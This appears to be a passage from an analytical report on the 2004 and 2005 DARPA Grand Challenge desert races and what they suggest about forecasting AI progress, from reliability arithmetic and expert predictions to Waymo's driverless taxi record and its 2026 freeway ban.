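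The camera was unreliable at long range. In tests on data from the 2004 course, the chosen method recognised 88 per cent of drivable ground at 35 to 50 metres on flat roads, but only 55 per cent beyond 50 metres on mountain roads. The team therefore never used the camera to steer. If it detected no clear road within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph and relied on its lasers. Stanley would probably have finished without the camera, but Stanford might not have won. Thrun and colleagues estimated that Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes, almost exactly Sandstorm's time.

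Stanley also slowed down for rough ground. The shock from a bump grows roughly in proportion to speed, so when a shock exceeded a set limit, the software slowed the car enough to keep the next similar bump within that limit, then gradually let the speed rise again. The team chose the limit and the rate of recovery to match how a human driver behaved on rugged terrain. Rough or steep ground limited Stanley's speed for 18 per cent of the race.

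One of Stanley's simplest and most useful methods was to keep near the middle of the road. Rocks, bushes and fence posts mostly stand beside desert roads, so a car in the middle will miss most of them without having to detect them. The software estimated the two edges of the road from the laser map and smoothed the estimates over time, so that a single rock hardly moved them but a continuous bank did. The planner then steered Stanley gradually towards the centre.

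This made Stanley less dependent on its planned path than Sandstorm had been at the hairpin in 2004. Before the start, Stanley's software smoothed DARPA's waypoints into a continuous curve, which the car used only as a reference line and could shift left or right of. If GPS error moved the line, the car could recentre itself using its lasers. In Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow descent with a sheer drop near the end of the course, Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre line. Thrun and colleagues suspected that driving on the line would have been fatal in many places in the pass.

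Stanley still needed some luck. Its laser data stalled 17 times, almost always between miles 22 and 35, and the resulting errors put phantom obstacles on the map. Four of these incidents caused significant swerves, one of which briefly took the car onto a roadside bank that happened to be drivable. The team's slides list a hard drive problem and an operating system problem as possible causes, with a question mark after each.

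### Carnegie Mellon's second attempt

Stanford's preparation on race morning was almost entirely automatic, and a laptop smoothed the route in about 20 seconds. Carnegie Mellon kept its human route planners. *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain*, the team's article on the race, describes combining simple components with a route prepared in advance by people, and using both lidar and radar to follow trails and avoid obstacles. Carnegie Mellon's vehicles now planned onboard using a map built from sensor data, which Sandstorm had lacked in 2004. They had also driven over 3,500 kilometres of desert trails before the race, about eight times the distance Sandstorm had driven in Nevada before the 2004 race.

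H1ghlander started first, five minutes ahead of Stanley, but mechanical trouble, reportedly with its engine, slowed it. The race timings fit a gradual loss of speed better than a single breakdown. Stanley had caught up by mile 73.5, where DARPA paused Stanley to keep the two apart. After a second pause, Stanley followed within a few hundred yards for much of the next 27 miles, until DARPA stopped H1ghlander at mile 101.5 and let Stanley pass. Allowing for the staggered start and Stanley's pauses, H1ghlander was about 14 minutes behind at that point and 21 minutes behind at the finish.

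H1ghlander would have won if it had been about 5 per cent faster, and a healthy engine might have given it that speed. Stanford's learning methods and Carnegie Mellon's detailed route planning were both good enough to finish, so Stanley's victory is weak evidence that Stanford's approach was better.

### How much of the gain came from easier conditions

DARPA had also changed the contest. It doubled the prize to $2 million and received 195 applications, 160 of them from new teams. Its staff reviewed 136 videos, then visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle attempt three runs on a 200-metre course with turns and obstacles. They chose 43 teams for the qualifying event, whose 2.5-mile course included a tunnel that blocked GPS. All 23 vehicles that DARPA sent to the desert had completed this course at least once, whereas in 2004 eight of the 15 vehicles selected had not finished their trials.

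Stricter selection helps explain why so few vehicles failed near the start, but it explains much less about why five finished, because screening out weak vehicles does not improve the best ones. The larger prize and larger pool of applicants could have produced better vehicles by attracting more effort, but they did not make the driving easier.

The change of course matters more. The 2004 route led quickly into narrow mountain switchbacks, while the 2005 route began on a dry lake bed and had its worst stretch, Beer Bottle Pass, at the end. Stanley covered the first seven miles in 17 minutes, so passing the 2004 distance record was a modest achievement. Sandstorm might have gone farther in 2004 on such ground, since its longest test runs were 28 miles, a distance that would have placed it about eleventh in 2005.

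The 2005 course had less climbing than the 2004 course, but more curves and generally narrower roads. It had more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees and more than 50 utility poles along the road's edge, and in many places a vehicle that strayed from the centre would sink into soft sand.

Stanley's drive over the old course in July is the best evidence that an easier route does not explain the whole gain. Even if a human had to take over every 20 miles, Stanley was getting much farther between failures than any vehicle had on the same ground in 2004, and it still had three months of development left.

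### A race of software

DARPA concluded that the competition was "in large measure a software race", but its claim that every vehicle had been mechanically capable of finishing at a fairly high speed is too strong. Of the 14 unfinished runs with a reported cause, about six ended because of mechanical or electrical trouble, including the four longest. None of the eight vehicles stopped by software or sensing faults got past mile 22. Good software seems to have let vehicles travel far enough for their hardware to wear out or break.

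Stanley's winning software could not tell tall grass from rocks, much the same problem TerraMax had in 2004, and it could not drive in traffic. The only other competitor Stanley met was H1ghlander, which was standing still when Stanley passed it.

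## What the two races show about forecasting AI progress

People draw two opposite lessons from the history of driverless vehicles. One is that a public failure is poor evidence that a task is far off, since five vehicles crossed the desert only nineteen months after the best of 13 had stopped at mile 7.4. Driverless taxis, however, took much longer to arrive than early test drives had led people to expect, which suggests that a first success is poor evidence that a product is near. Both lessons can be true, and the same arithmetic explains much of both.

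### A claim from 2004 and an announcement from 2010

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT made the best-known argument of the first kind in their book *Race Against the Machine*, excerpted in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012). They start from *The New Division of Labor*, a 2004 book in which economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving in traffic as an example of work that computers could not easily take over. Levy and Murnane wrote that a left turn against oncoming traffic involved so many factors that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind a driver's behaviour.

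Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that the results of the 2004 race supported this conclusion. In October 2010, Google announced that its modified Toyota Priuses had driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads with no human involvement, and over 140,000 miles with slight help from someone in the driver's seat. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concluded that the challenge had "largely been met".

Some details of this argument are wrong or overstated. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that the leading vehicle of 2004 took hours to cover its few miles, but Sandstorm reached its last hairpin after 25 minutes. They also presented Levy and Murnane as asserting that driving in traffic could not be automated. In the passage they quote, Levy and Murnane wrote only that such tasks are enormously difficult "at present" and that computers cannot "easily" replace truck drivers. *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*,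 a version of the argument published in MIT Sloan Management Review, corrects the length of the course from 150 miles to 142 and drops the claim about hours, but still overstates what Levy and Murnane wrote.

The 2004 race tested Levy and Murnane's claim only indirectly, because the course had no ordinary traffic. Computers that could not drive along an empty desert trail were presumably not ready for a city, so the result supported their view of the technology in 2004. It did not show how quickly the technology would improve.

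"Largely been met" was premature too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, recently put human drivers' crash rate at 4.06 per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would average about 0.6 crashes in 140,000 miles. Google's cars had been in one accident, when another driver rear-ended one of them at a traffic light. With so few miles, and a person ready to take over, nobody could have known whether the software was safer than a human or several times more dangerous.

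The journalist John Naughton drew a more modest conclusion from the same comparison. In *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, he wrote that assumptions about what machines could do urgently needed revising because of Google's car, but that he did not expect autonomous vehicles on the roads any time soon.

### The wait after a perfect drive

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, is a prominent source for the second lesson. In about 2013, a friend at Google's self-driving project took him for a half-hour ride on streets and highways around Palo Alto, and nobody had to intervene. He recalled in a talk reported by Electrek (2025) that he thought at the time that self-driving was imminent.

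On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Karpathy explained the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99 per cent of the time has two. Each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold and, by Karpathy's rule of thumb, takes the same amount of work. He thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three nines in five years. Demonstrations no longer impress him because they show only the first nine or so. He said the gap between demonstration and product is widest where mistakes have severe consequences, as in driving and serious software engineering.

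His host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected to using driverless cars to forecast AI in general. He suggested that much of the delay with cars went into basic perception and enough common sense to handle unfamiliar scenes. General-purpose AI models already have much of this, he argued, so using them in a new field might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy was not sure how much of this the models had without further work, and thought they still had many gaps. He agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything that has to operate in the physical world.

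Rodney Brooks, who has worked in robotics since the 1970s, keeps a more systematic record. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. The target dates for 18 of them had passed, and by his count none of the 20 had come true.

Brooks's own forecasts, dated 1 January 2018, have done better, though one of them looks wrong. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He says that Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, offered what looked and felt like such a service in San Francisco eight years early. He declines to count it because Waymo's cars can call on remote staff for help and do not always stop where he wants. But his 2018 wording did not mention remote staff, and most passengers would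 call the service driverless, so on an ordinary reading he was too pessimistic.

He may also have underestimated how fast Waymo would spread. In January 2026 he thought it had a good chance of doubling from five US cities to ten during the year. By November it was running in 13 areas according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), or 15 according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. This somewhat supports Patel's view that expanding a working system to a new city is much quicker than building the system. Brooks's prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028 still looks likely to hold, because Waymo would have to more than triple its reach in 2027.

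The lag between a demonstration of self-driving and the arrival of driverless cars depends heavily on which demonstration someone picks as the start. In online debates about AI timelines, people sometimes count from the DARPA races, and one estimate is that driverless cars arrived 14 to 17 years after the "DARPA grand challenge". That estimate assumes they arrived between 2021 and 2024, so it must count from DARPA's urban race in 2007. Counting from the 2004 race gives 17 to 20 years. Karpathy and Brooks don't mention the DARPA races in their discussions of self-driving. Karpathy begins with a truck that Carnegie Mellon had driving itself on roads in 1986, and counting from then gives 35 to 38 years.

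### Miles per failure

A small change in how often a vehicle fails can greatly change its chance of finishing a long course. The calculation below is original to this report and is based on the distances in the two races.

In 2004, all 13 attempts failed after covering about 29 miles in total, or 2.2 miles per failure. In 2005, 23 vehicles covered about 1,112 miles with 18 failures, or 62 miles per failure. This counts TerraMax as a success because it completed the route, though it exceeded the time limit. By this measure, reliability improved about 28-fold.

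If a vehicle is equally likely to fail on every mile, then

chance of finishing = exp(−distance / miles per failure)

For 2004 this gives exp(−142 / 2.2), which is practically zero. For 2005 it gives exp(−132 / 62), or about 12 per cent for each vehicle. The next table applies the formula to a 132-mile course with 23 starters.

| Miles per failure | Chance that a given vehicle finishes | Chance that at least one of 23 finishes |
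|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Practically nil | Practically nil |
| 10 | 1 in 540,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 20 | 0.14% | 3% |
| 40 | 3.7% | 58% |
| 62 | 12% | 94% |

Suppose DARPA had held a race every few months while reliability rose steadily. Spectators would almost certainly have seen every vehicle fail in every race while reliability improved ninefold, from 2.2 to 20 miles per failure. One more doubling, to 40 miles per failure, would have made it more likely than not that at least one vehicle finished. Someone who looked only at whether any vehicle finished would have seen no progress, then a sudden breakthrough. The distances the vehicles covered are more informative, but nobody could have told from the 2004 distances alone how fast the vehicles were improving, because a trend needs at least two measurements.

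The formula is crude because failure rates vary with the terrain, and the 2004 course had its switchbacks early. Five of the 13 attempts in 2004 also ended at or near the start. Excluding them raises the 2004 figure to 3.6 miles per failure and reduces the improvement to about 17-fold.

The formula predicts between two and three finishers in 2005, but there were five, probably because the best teams were much more reliable than the average.

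DARPA's stricter selection in 2005 is a more serious worry because it could have raised the average by keeping weak vehicles out. But 11 of the 12 teams that attempted the 2004 course also raced in 2005. With one vehicle counted per team in 2005, these 11 improved about 26-fold, from 2.4 to 62 miles per failure, so new entrants do not explain the gain. The easier opening miles must explain some of it, but Stanley's tests on the old course suggest that they do not explain most of it.

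The same formula shows why an early success can mislead. A vehicle that breaks down every 62 miles on average is useless as a taxi, yet it has a one-in-eight chance of completing a 132-mile race. If Karpathy's half-hour ride covered 15 miles, a car that needed help every 30 miles on average would have had about a 60 per cent chance of completing it without help.

In Karpathy's terms, where each nine is a tenfold improvement, a 28-fold improvement is about 1.4 nines. Human drivers crash about once every 246,000 miles at the insurance institute's rate. That is roughly 4,000 times as far as the 2005 field drove per failure, so matching them required another 3.6 nines, which would have taken about four years at the pace of the two races. A forecaster who extended the trend would have expected driverless cars to match human drivers by late 2009, but Waymo did not open a fully driverless service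 to the general public until 2020, in the Phoenix area.

That comparison wrongly treats getting stuck in sand and crashing into another car as the same kind of failure. It also ignores the change of task from an empty desert to a city. But a forecaster in 2005 who looked only at the rate of improvement would have made the same mistakes.

### What people predicted

Showing that the 2004 failure misled people would require forecasts from the time, and few are on record. Some participants expected on the eve of the first race that nobody would finish, and they were right. Nagle's verdict on line scanners, written three months after the race, was wrong. The New Atlantis reported after the first race that DARPA expected to hold the second in 2006. DARPA held it sooner, but that forecast was only about scheduling.

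The day after Stanley's win, *Stanford Beats Odds, Wins Robo-Race*, a report on Military.com, said that until recently people had considered such a feat close to science fiction. Recollections like this tend to make a success look more surprising. In the same report, Tether said the achievement was "closer to the Wright brothers" than to a moon shot. The comparison was a good one, since the first scheduled passenger airline began service only about ten years after the Wrights' first flight.

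Longer-range forecasts about driverless vehicles were mostly too optimistic. Congress's 2015 goal for unmanned combat vehicles was more a target than a prediction, and the armed forces missed it by a wide margin. In the mid-2010s Business Insider's research service forecast that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. That figure was far too high for cars that need no driver. Even in August 2025, Waymo had only about 1,800 vehicles in five cities, according to an estimate that Brooks cites. But the forecast also counted cars that could steer, brake and accelerate with limited input from a driver, so it was less unrealistic than its headline suggested.

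Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, traced well-known predictions back to their sources and found that later writers often exaggerated how much hype there had been. In one famous example, a 1970 magazine article quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising human-level intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee exaggerated in the other direction when they turned Levy and Murnane's "at present" into a claim that machines could not do the job.

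People may also retell the story of the two races because it turned out well. The Google Lunar X Prize, announced in 2007, offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back pictures. The organisers extended the deadline several times and closed the contest in 2018 with the prize unclaimed. Whittaker, who had led Carnegie Mellon's desert team, founded one of the companies that competed. In 2019 a former contestant made the first private attempt to land on the Moon, but its spacecraft crashed.

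Few people cite that contest as evidence about the pace of technology. It posed a very different problem, with launch costs far beyond the budget of most DARPA entrants, so it does not offset the evidence from the desert races. But forecasters need to know how often a quick success follows a failed first attempt, and they cannot estimate that from one famous case.

### From an empty desert to a city taxi

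The desert races tested a narrow part of driving. DARPA supplied the route and speed limits and paused vehicles that came too close to one another. Almost every obstacle was stationary, apart from an occasional competitor. Nobody rode inside, and the only consequence of getting stuck was losing the race. The software had to find drivable ground and stay on it, but it did not have to predict what people would do next.

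A taxi has to make that kind of prediction all day. Brooks describes an empty Waymo that came down his steep street in San Francisco while a delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out beyond the side of a truck. The car tried three times to squeeze past. Brooks stood in its way each time, and it eventually turned around, he suspects with remote help. He thought every human driver would have understood the scene and found another route. Stanley's map of obstacles and drivable ground would have been little use there, because the car had to work out what the people were doing.

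DARPA added traffic in its 2007 Urban Challenge, held on a former air base in California. Vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other robots and cars with human drivers. In the trials, they also had to turn left across oncoming traffic, the example Levy and Murnane had chosen three years earlier. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course, and Carnegie Mellon won. But the event took place on a single day, on closed streets with professional drivers and no pedestrians.

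Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told the venture capital firm a16z that about a dozen people, a number of them from the DARPA competitions, started Google's self-driving project in 2009. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, wrote the 2010 announcement that impressed Brynjolfsson and McAfee. The project became Waymo in 2016. The races clearly helped bring together the people who built the first large driverless taxi service, which may have mattered more than anything the vehicles did in the desert.

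Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026, according to Claims Journal (2026), and more than half a million by mid-November, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company wrote in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but it seems likely to miss that target.

The evidence on safety is good. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Sataua reports, found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, and Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 such crashes. The insurance institute's independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent below the human rate. The advantage was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco,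 according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

Even so, on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Several had driven into construction zones, and one had tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. Yet Waymo had worked with the California Highway Patrol on freeway procedures before it began the service, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

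The freeway ban only partly supports the view that regulation and liability, more than technology, explain the long wait for driverless cars, since the regulator was responding to a real and repeated fault. A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still handle a rare situation poorly, and a large fleet encounters rare situations often.

Waymo also still relies on people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and the backlog of requests left stationary cars blocking junctions. Waymo does not publish how often its cars ask for help. Brooks reports a belief that they do so every few miles. If so, a Waymo would travel a shorter distance without human help than Stanley did in the desert. But Stanley had no way to ask for help, and a taxi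 that stops safely and gets an answer can continue its trip, so miles per failure is a poor way to compare the two.
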